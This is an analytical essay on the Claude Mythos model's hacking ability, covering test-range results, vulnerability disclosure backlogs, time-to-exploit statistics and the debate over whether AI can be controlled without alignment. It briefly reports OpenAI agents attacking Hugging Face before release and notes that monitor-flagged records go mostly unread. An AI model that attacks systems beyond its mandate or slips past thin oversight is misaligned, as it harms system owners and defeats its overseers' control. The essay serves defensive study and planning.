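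An experienced researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The bottleneck was triaging the bugs and fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher still considered Mythos an improvement because it found more bugs with less careful instructions. That gives some support to Anthropic's claim that engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one in the morning. It also makes the model more worrying, because more attackers can use a tool that requires less expertise.

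Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, thought Mythos's speed and its help in reducing false alarms were real advantages, but compared it to a Formula One car in the hands of someone who had only ridden a bike. Organisations needed enough computing power and good surrounding software to get the most from it. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that barrier to fall quickly.

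These practitioners' reports are useful, but they are weaker evidence of whether Mythos would be dangerous in criminal hands. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, so six quiet weeks are little reassurance about what attackers could do with it.

### A company network with no defenders

The first detailed outside test came in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and an instruction to attack, so it doesn't have to break in.

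Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its advantage was less obvious on shorter tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about as many as its rivals. This suggests that much of its advantage lay in completing long attacks.

The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was monitoring its network, it lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

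This evaluation changed Marcus's emphasis. In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, he still thought the media had oversold the model, and he found it "nowhere near as scary" as some commentators had made out. But he now accepted that it "really does arm attackers" more than earlier models had. He also worried that companies were installing large amounts of software written by AI agents, and that some of it might be the kind of weak target AISI described.

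AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

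According to Epoch AI, the version of Mythos that succeeded six times was the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, and the version that succeeded three times was an earlier internal one. The rise from three to six therefore does not show a month of progress, and AISI's first results understated the model Anthropic had announced. That understatement also helps to explain why some people saw nothing special in Mythos, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the weaker version.

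Ten attempts per version are also too few to compare the two precisely. If the versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software. In February, it calculated that the best models' 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. A test with no failures cannot show where a model's limit lies, and six tasks are a small sample, so AISI declined to say whether progress had permanently sped up.

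The institute promised tougher ranges with defences, but its later Zero Energy network, which two OpenAI models beat, still had no human security team.

### Firefox, curl and a criminal group

The most striking evidence from real software came from Mozilla, which announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Critics objected that Mythos had only three CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Both counts can be right, because one CVE may cover several flaws. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw.

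A better objection is that Mozilla may have searched harder. Epoch found the same problem with its count of high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits at the time, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws.

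One of Anthropic's private tests comes closest to comparing the models at equal effort. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the failures it caused by severity. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 failures in the two mildest grades, while Mythos produced 595. In the most serious grade, where the attacker gains full control of what the program does, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos had ten. These results, which outsiders cannot confirm, fit Epoch's conclusion that Mythos improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

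The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had a very different experience from Mozilla's. Several AI scanners had already checked their code when someone ran Mythos on it in the spring. Epoch reports that the scan found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four reports that proved wrong. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

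Epoch took this to mean that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos could find in curl. Another possibility is that the scan may have missed flaws that were still there. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one at the project's second-highest severity level. The project had published only two others that severe since 2021. Stenberg doesn't say who found it or with what tools. Unless programmers introduced nearly all 22 after the spring, some were already in the code when Mythos scanned it. The scan was therefore a disappointing result for Mythos, or at least for the way that person used it, but it didn't show that curl had few flaws left to find.

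In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says Anthropic doesn't officially disclose which model the service uses, so this isn't a direct test of Mythos. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

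The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Mythos's severity ratings far more often than that. The difference may be partly due to the software, and curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But maintainers know how people use their program, and they may dismiss a flaw that looks serious in isolation. Their verdicts on the thousands of Mythos findings will be more reliable than the contractors'.

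There is less evidence from attackers. According to the Reuters analysis, Google announced on 11 May that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. Google called the case the first of its kind. Reuters doesn't connect the group to Mythos, which Anthropic was still restricting, so the case doesn't support Anthropic's claims about its own model. It does suggest that criminals could already use AI to find new flaws, as one would expect from AISLE's argument about cheaper models.

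### How the claims stand

| Claim | Strongest check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities | People checked 1,752 findings and judged 90.6% real, by Ottenheimer's reading of Anthropic's update | Thousands of real flaws are likely; their severity is less certain |
| It found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser | Public fixes for FreeBSD and OpenBSD; Mozilla's 271 fixes for Firefox | Confirmed for some systems; in April, the browser exploits rested on hashes |
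| It wrote 181 Firefox exploits against 2 for Opus 4.6 | ExploitBench, whose creators verified code execution on 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine | A large lead is well supported; the Firefox test lacked the browser's sandbox and relied mostly on two bugs |
| It is far better than earlier models at finding flaws | Epoch AI's review of the public evidence | Unclear, because spending on searches rose at the same time |
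| People without security training can use it to get working exploits | An early user's account to Reuters that it needs less careful instructions | Plausible, but without a published outside trial |
| It can carry out a long network attack by itself | AISI's 32-step range, completed in 3 of 10 and then 6 of 10 attempts | Confirmed for a network without defenders, after initial access |

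## The argument that frontier AI changes operations

Security practitioners who describe Mythos as a change of tempo rely, knowingly or not, on a general theory of how technologies affect societies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the best-known version of that theory for AI. The two computer scientists mean their title as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They object to treating AI as if it were a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps soon superintelligent.

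### From invention to everyday use

The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it widely. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Most recent advances in AI have not reached the diffusion stage.

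Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage. A model may have an impressive ability but be too unreliable to sell as a product. People need time to learn a new tool. Organisations may have to rearrange their work, as factories did when they switched to electricity, and some uses have to wait for new laws. Narayanan therefore expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

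He also shows why the number of users is a poor guide to a technology's effect. According to his slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Figures like these go out of date quickly, but a tool will still have little effect if nearly everyone uses it for only a few minutes a week.

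Narayanan's example of a forecast that ignored all this comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

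In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the theory to a claim about causes. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many steps separate a new ability from its effect on society. Individuals, companies and governments can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor cite predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, published in 2021. His technical forecasts proved "eerily accurate", but those about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he later conceded to one of the two writers.

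### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think a person can accept their argument about safety without accepting their argument about the economy, and vice versa. The safety argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. A model might plan a bank's transfers perfectly and still be unable to move any money, because the bank hasn't given it access to the accounts. That limit lies in the bank's systems, so making the model more capable doesn't automatically remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external in this way.

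People could then control AI without solving the alignment problem. An operator can give an agent only the permissions its task needs, log what it does, require approval before any irreversible step and shut it down if it misbehaves. Engineers have long used such measures with unreliable machines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough.

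Hacking is the hardest ability for this argument to account for, because many external limits are software. Access controls only stop a model that can't break them, and in AISI's Zero Energy tests two OpenAI models took over a hardened network that had no human defenders. Human monitoring might have stopped them, but people can't monitor everything. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the records that automated monitors flag. Control needs a great deal of labour, though it may not need a scientific breakthrough, and the theory itself predicts that organisations will be slow to provide that labour.

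Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Narayanan argues in his slides that restriction concentrates power and makes any shock more sudden, presumably because most people would have had no chance to prepare.

Project Glasswing combined the two approaches. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and used the delay to help selected defenders repair their software. At hacking, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so such a delay will probably be short. The delay's value depends on how many repairs people finish before it ends.

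### Fast adopters and machines that act

The essay has attracted many critics. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects it remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is right. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name. Its author understood Narayanan to be describing a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and doubts that anyone should call such a world normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world but wouldn't have made clear what they were arguing against.

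The speed of adoption is a more serious problem for this argument. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, disputes its account of how quickly AI spreads and was surprised that it barely mentions AI systems improving themselves. The companies that build AI face the fewest obstacles to adopting it, and Anthropic already uses agents for much of its research. If the danger comes from research inside a few companies, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't delay it.

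Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. Their reply is plausible, but whether it is right depends on how much those bottlenecks would slow progress, and Chan and colleagues could not settle that either.

Agents also fit the theory less well than earlier tools did. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, unlike electricity, which does nothing until somebody connects a machine to it. Agents can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. One could answer that a developer who gives an agent internet access has effectively deployed it, but then deployment happens much earlier than most regulators and customers assume.

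According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two authors have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For instance, two agents might each complete 95% of their tasks, but one fails harmlessly while the other occasionally deletes a database.

News about models can't do much to refute the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it, since they expect slow effects even if abilities advance quickly. They admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Evidence about adoption and harm could still count against it, and they plan to turn their leaderboard for agents into an early warning system for abilities that could have large real-world effects.

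They also argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where sheer computation lets machines far outperform people. Searching for software flaws resembles chess more than most office work does, because attempts are easy to check and repeat. Fixing the flaws, however, requires persuading many organisations to change the software they run. Slow institutions delay both AI's harms and its benefits in the economy as a whole, but in security they mostly delay the defence, because criminals can use a working exploit without waiting for approval.

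### Cheap to find, slow to fix

The operational argument in security has four premises. First, AI makes flaws easier to find. Second, people still need a long time to confirm and fix them. Third, as a result, more exploitable flaws stay unfixed, or flaws stay unfixed for longer after attackers can exploit them. Fourth, changes in practice can keep the resulting risk tolerable.

There is good evidence that finding flaws has become cheaper. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* collects examples. In January 2026 Sean Heelan reported that his agents had written more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw at a cost of $50. Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft spent $600 over 30 days and found more than 100 exploitable flaws in Windows drivers from companies including Intel and Nvidia. Zero Day Clock campaigns for urgent action, so it has reason to choose striking cases. But in May, Anthropic wrote that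 several of its roughly 50 Glasswing partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious.

In a statement on Zero Day Clock's endorsements page, *The Signatories*, Dinkin and Kraft write that they reported 15 critical bugs to eight vendors and that only one was patched.

The fullest record of this gap comes from Anthropic (2026), which publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos and its other Claude models find in open-source software. The totals exclude flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own products.

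| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A row can include findings that the row above leaves out. Anthropic sent 1,862 of the reports after outside firms had checked them and 3,225 unchecked, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Some of the unpatched reports are therefore probably mistaken. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Even so, the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had passed on after review. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

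The gap between reported and patched vulnerabilities has widened since spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to totals that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over roughly the next five months, reports rose by 3,491 and patches by 532, or between six and seven new reports for every patch. The true ratio is probably a little higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings before it published the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

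In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, which is how long finders customarily wait before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason now explains much less, because by November every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, they would cover only about 39% of them.

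Others doubted the figures themselves. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none had a patch, and he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without the details. In September, after Anthropic had released more data, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's totals with its public list of findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported finding 202 fixed flaws on the list, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. Either number supports the point that fixing is slow.

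Garrity's comparison of severity ratings matters more. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in May. Mythos had rated 1,752 findings high or critical, and reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed that severity for only 1,094 of them. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, and maintainers may be right to leave some of it alone.

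Delay is still risky. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers presumably can too.

A commenter on Schneier's blog relayed the question of why Anthropic didn't attach a patch to every report from the start. A model can write a patch, but a maintainer still has to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. For example, Anthropic's scanning service suggested a faulty change to curl.

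Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster because they don't have to write to volunteers and wait for a reply. According to Anthropic, users of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available model. This is a company's figure about its own product, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious. But it suggests that much of the delay in patching open-source software comes from coordination between people, and that better coordination could shorten it.

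### A backlog that can shrink

A simple model shows when slow fixing becomes a growing problem:

*monthly change in backlog* = *reports arriving* − *reports fixed*

Suppose a team receives 300 reports a month and can fix 120. Its backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 2,160 after a year. If AI doubles the number of reports to 600 while the team stays the same size, the backlog grows by 480 a month.

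The team doesn't have to fix every report, though. If triage safely sets aside 70% of the 300 monthly reports because they are mistaken, duplicated or harmless in practice, only 90 need a fix. The team can fix 120, so the backlog shrinks by 30 a month. At that rate, it would take six years to clear the 2,160 reports left over from the first year. If the team applies the same triage to those reports, 648 remain, which it can clear in about 22 months.

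The assumption of setting aside 70% has some support, because curl's maintainers decided that an even larger share of the scanning service's reports weren't vulnerabilities. But curl is unusually well examined, and other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

Triage is hard to do safely. The team sets aside 210 reports each month, and if it misjudges 2% of them, nobody will be working on about 50 real problems a year. Triage also takes time. If it takes up a quarter of the team's hours, fixes fall from 120 to 90 a month, and the backlog stops growing but never shrinks.

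The model also depends on most flaws being safe to postpone. Caleb Sima of the security company WhiteRabbit, another of the Clock's signatories, estimates that less than 5% of vulnerabilities are ever weaponized, and warns that no patching schedule would work if AI raised that share to 60%. Of the 300 reports each month, 15 would be urgent at 5% and 180 at 60%. At the higher rate, a team that can fix 120 would fall behind however well it sorted them. Sima gives no evidence that the share will rise that far, but such a rise would do more damage than any other change to the claim that new practice can contain the risk.

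### Days open to attack

A second model describes a single flaw. Counting both times from the day the flaw becomes public,

*days exposed* = *patch time* − *exploit time*

with a minimum of zero. A company that patches after 30 days is safe if attackers need 60 days to produce an exploit. If they need one day, the same company is exposed for 29 days, although its own work hasn't got any slower. Halving the patch time to 15 days leaves 14 days of exposure.

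If attackers begin exploiting a flaw two days before it becomes public, even a company that patches on the day of disclosure has been exposed for two days. During that time, it has to rely on measures that work without a patch. In May, Anthropic recommended several old ones, including safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and detailed logs.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* uses records from 10,000 organisations to compare how quickly organisations fix flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them. It examines 52 prominent flaws for which the company knew when attacks began. Organisations fixed 88% of these flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, and attackers had a working exploit for half of the 52 before disclosure. Qualys, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, chose flaws that attackers were known to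 have used, so the results show how organisations fare against the most dangerous flaws, not typical ones.

Zero Day Clock claims that organisations are exposed for "99.9% of the vulnerability lifecycle". It assumes that attackers have an exploit within an hour, that attacks begin within 24 hours and that patching takes about 20 days. An exploit harms nobody until someone uses it, so the time from the first attacks to the patch is a better measure. On these assumptions, that is about 95% of the 20 days. Even this figure applies only to flaws that attackers exploit, which by the project's own count are about 1.5% of those in the CVE catalogue.

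The catalogue leaves out flaws in a company's own websites. Scott Gerlach of StackHawk, which sells tools for testing website code, compares SQL injection on such sites, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page, with its use against the file-transfer product MOVEit. When criminals attacked MOVEit this way in 2023, the flaw had a catalogue entry within days, and security companies rushed to respond.

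In 2015, attackers used the same technique on three pages of the telecoms company TalkTalk and stole the details of 156,959 customers. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, points out that nobody could have issued a warning about those pages, because only TalkTalk ran them. The problem is now worse for any company that doesn't test its own code, because searching for flaws takes less effort and attackers can look at targets that were once too small to be worth an expert's time.

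### Has the time to exploit collapsed?

Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created Zero Day Clock to track it, and dozens of security executives have endorsed the project. Its best-known claim is that the average fell from 2.3 years for vulnerabilities from 2018 to less than a day for those from 2026. Gerlach quotes an August version in which the first known attack comes, on average, 23 hours before disclosure.

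The published figures differ a good deal. In March 2026, the average for that year was 1.6 days. In May, Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* put it at 2.4 days, based on only 44 flaws, so a few new entries could have moved it by days. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) gives just over a day. Zero Day Clock's medians also vary. Its narrative page gives 84 days for 2021 and four hours for 2024, while its table gives 68 days and half a day.

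The definition has also changed. In February, Zero Day Clock measured the time to the first working exploit and counted demonstration code on GitHub, even if nobody had used it in an attack. It also treated negative times as zero when calculating medians. The later method requires confirmed attacks and keeps the negative values. Readers therefore can't treat the successive headline figures as a single trend.

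A deeper problem is what statisticians call right-censoring. Recent flaws haven't been public long enough to show long delays. Suppose that attackers exploit half of all flaws after one day and the other half after 730 days. The true average is 365.5 days. Someone who looks four months after disclosure sees only the fast half and calculates an average of one day. The slow cases haven't happened yet, so the average is too low even though attackers haven't sped up.

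The Clock is very vulnerable to right-censoring because it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. A flaw from 1 January 2026 could show a delay of at most about 130 days by the time of the May table, while a flaw from 2018 could show one of eight years. Zero Day Clock lists right-censoring as a limitation and acknowledges that it biases recent values downward, but neither its data filters nor its steps for calculating the yearly averages include a correction. The project also reports that an "independent agent" audited its figures. The audit confirmed that the calculations gave the expected numbers, but this doesn't show whether missing exploits distort them.

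Gerlach accepts that this bias exists but wrongly claims that it "cannot manufacture" a negative average, and so concludes that the average will stay negative as more of the year's data comes in. Suppose that attackers exploit half of all flaws one day before disclosure and half 730 days after it. The true average is 364.5 days, but an observer after four months would see only the early attacks and calculate an average of minus one day. A negative average does require some attacks before disclosure, but those were already happening in 2018. The Clock classes 19% of the exploited flaws from that year as zero-days, yet the average for all exploited flaws from that year was 830 days.

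The same bias misled Tom's Hardware, which cited one of the Clock's charts to report that no current vulnerability remains unexploited after six weeks. The chart covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so its line has to reach zero. About 98.5% of the flaws published since 2018 have no confirmed attack.

Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 the company had reported. The average can't include the 455 still unpatched, so the real average will be longer, perhaps much longer.

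Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018. The American government's catalogue began only in 2021, and it gives the date officials added a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. So delays from the Clock's early years can look longer than they were, while those from recent years look shorter.

Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the Clock's sources, but the criticism is specific enough for others to check. The Clock starts counting when a flaw gets its official catalogue entry, which can be later than its first public disclosure. If researchers publish a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the entry appears on 10 March, the Clock records minus five days and counts the flaw as a zero-day, although defenders had four days' warning. For 2024, Jericho found 320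 zero-days in the Clock and 89 in VulnDB.

Older evidence also suggests that the 2.3 years never measured how long attackers needed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) found that developers had built more than 70% of the exploits in one collection within 31 days. Long delays before an attack must often have had other causes, such as attackers' lack of interest or nobody watching for attacks.

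Still, some of the decline is probably real. By May 2026, flaws from 2023 had been observable for more than two years, and their median time to exploit was 5.3 days, compared with 771 days for flaws from 2018. Right-censoring can't account for a difference that large, though poor early records could account for part of it. Google's threat researchers also found a decline using other data. Of the publicly known flaws that attackers went on to exploit in 2023, 12% were exploited within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. In earlier years, at least a quarter had taken more than six months.

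Most of that decline came before AI models were much use to attackers, so the Clock is weak evidence that frontier AI caused it. Direct tests, such as Mythos's results on ExploitBench, are better evidence that AI will shorten the time to exploit. The operational argument also doesn't require an average below zero. CPO Magazine gives a median of 15 days for the known flaws of 2023, and a company that patches after 30 days is already exposed to a flaw like that for about two weeks.

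## How security teams have put the operational view into practice

Within five days of Anthropic announcing Mythos, a group of security professionals had written a plan for dealing with it. *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (Evron, Mogull and Lee, 2026) sets out what chief information security officers should begin that week, over the next 45 days and over the next 12 months. Four organizations published the briefing together: the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit known for its security standards; the SANS Institute, which trains security staff; [un]prompted, a conference on AI and security; and the generative AI project of OWASP, a volunteer group that works on software security.

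### Written in a weekend

More than 60 people contributed to the briefing and more than 250 CISOs reviewed it in a single weekend, according to the SANS Institute (2026). Gadi Evron, the lead author, said the work was done quickly because CISOs "needed it now, not when it was perfect". The contributors include Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); Heather Adkins, Google's CISO; Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA; and Bruce Schneier, who later criticized Anthropic's vulnerability figures.

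Several of the briefing's contributors have a commercial interest in the subject. Evron runs Knostic, whose *The AI Vulnerability Storm* promotes the briefing alongside the company's product for protecting AI agents and coding assistants. Another contributor, Sounil Yu, is Knostic's chief technology officer. SANS sells training. The briefing's download page, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), has offered corporate membership with "Frontier Ready Support" for $9,000. Companies that didn't write the briefing also use it to promote their products. Zscaler's *Mythos Ready Security Program* matches the security firm's products to all 11 of the briefing's recommended actions. In August, Zscaler, Qualys and Rubrik joined the CSAI Foundation (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's offshoot for AI security.

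The contributors say they represent only themselves, and much of their advice predates all of these products. But advice to adopt AI agents quickly and then protect them creates the market Knostic serves, so it needs more scrutiny than advice to keep an inventory.

The CSA last revised its April briefing on 1 May and was offering no newer edition in late November. A summary of version 1.0 of *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* shows some changes since the release on 14 April. The revision links its risks to five published security frameworks instead of four and adds Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes. It gives an average time to exploit of nine hours for 2026, whereas Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reported just under 20 hours in mid-April. Both figures come from the Zero Day Clock, whose recent averages are too low. The tables of risks and actions are still marked as drafts.

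### Ten questions, thirteen risks, eleven actions

The briefing asks CISOs to start with ten questions about what their organisation can actually do. In plain terms, they are:

1. What is the organisation's position on AI?
2. Can employees use coding agents?
3. What is its legal position on open-source software?
4. Does it control its code repositories, and the plugins and other add-ons that its agents use?
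5. Does a code change have to wait before it reaches live systems?
6. Can the security team make changes itself, or only advise?
7. What was the fastest change to live systems that security made necessary in the past year?
8. Does it keep track of its most valuable systems and data?
9. How does it agree priorities for urgent work with outside suppliers?
10. What do its executives mean by "urgent"?

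Question 7 is the most useful because the answer is a fact about the past. If the fastest change took 19 days, a three-day deadline for fixes is only an aspiration. The answer to Question 6 often explains the delay. In many companies, the security team finds a flaw, but another team with its own priorities, maintenance schedule and chain of approvals has to fix it. The Hacker News' *Mythos Didn't Break Your Security Program. Your Exposure Window Could* (2026) identifies this handover as the weak point of most programmes.

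The risk register, a table that a company can copy into its own records, lists 13 risks: five critical, seven high and one medium. The critical risks are faster exploitation by attackers, too little AI automation, unmanaged AI agents, slow detection and response, and outdated risk models. A company can therefore face a critical risk from automating too little or from automating carelessly.

Each of the 11 actions has a start time, from "this week" to the next six months, and a horizon of up to a year. Some reduce a risk directly, while others help staff work faster or change how the organisation makes decisions. The list starts with pointing AI agents at the organisation's own code this week and ends with setting up a VulnOps team within 12 months.

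The briefing also includes a summary for the board, which the playbook *Mythos-ready Security Program* describes as a 90-day template. A CISO can use it to ask for staff, money and authority over other departments. One argument suited to the board, which SANS highlights, is that once AI can find flaws cheaply, regulators and courts may expect companies to have looked for them. SANS cited the EU's AI Act, which was then due to introduce further requirements in August 2026. The argument is plausible, but it is still a prediction.

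### The actions as daily work

To review its own code, a team might choose an internet-facing program and give an AI agent a copy of the code on an isolated machine. A second agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw, so developers see only the flaws it can reproduce. Once the team has checked the existing code, it adds the same review to the automated system that tests and releases every change. The briefing recommends commercial tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and several open-source ones, including one from Knostic.

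SANS points out that this first action "skips governance entirely". Companies probably can't skip it for long, because an outside supplier's agent may send their source code to that supplier. Rich Mogull, one of the three lead authors, told Help Net Security that companies ideally need approved providers, approved uses, enterprise subscriptions and training.

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them. Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents* (2026) covers a CSA survey of 902 IT and security professionals. In about half of the incidents in live systems, the team had found the flaw before release but it reached customers anyway, so better scanning would not have prevented those incidents.

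Continuous patching means installing updates as they arrive rather than in monthly or quarterly batches. Organisations typically install a patch on a few machines first, run automatic tests, and then either extend it to the rest or reverse it. Smaller changes are easier to undo, and a mistake on five machines does less harm than one on 5,000. Phil Venables, a former CISO of Google Cloud and another contributor, expects much of the work to fall on infrastructure and development teams. He adds that organisations have commercial reasons to stay up to date anyway.

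All of this depends on an inventory, and Mogull explained the procedure in IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities* (2026). A company lists its systems and marks which ones it can patch. It begins with those exposed to the internet, such as web servers, gateways and network equipment, and removes old firewalls that no longer receive updates. Cloud customers have less to do because the provider patches its own systems, but a customer who runs another company's firewall in the cloud still has to patch it.

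Some systems can't be patched quickly, and others will have flaws nobody knows about yet. Network segmentation limits what an attacker can reach from them. A manufacturer might allow its web shop to contact the stock database and nothing else, so an intruder in the shop can't reach the factory controls. The briefing pairs this with egress filtering, which restricts the outside addresses a server may contact and makes it harder to send stolen data out. Neither is a complete defence, as two OpenAI models showed when they took over AISI's hardened test network. But both give human defenders more time and more chances to notice an intruder.

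An organisation's own agents need similar limits. An agent that reviews code might have permission to read one repository and suggest changes, but not to approve them or see customers' passwords. It should have its own account, so that investigators can tell its actions from an employee's, and it should run only add-ons that somebody has checked. Few companies watch their AI closely enough to check that such limits hold. In the CSA survey, fewer than one in five respondents could see in real time what AI components in live systems were doing, and half could only reconstruct it afterwards.

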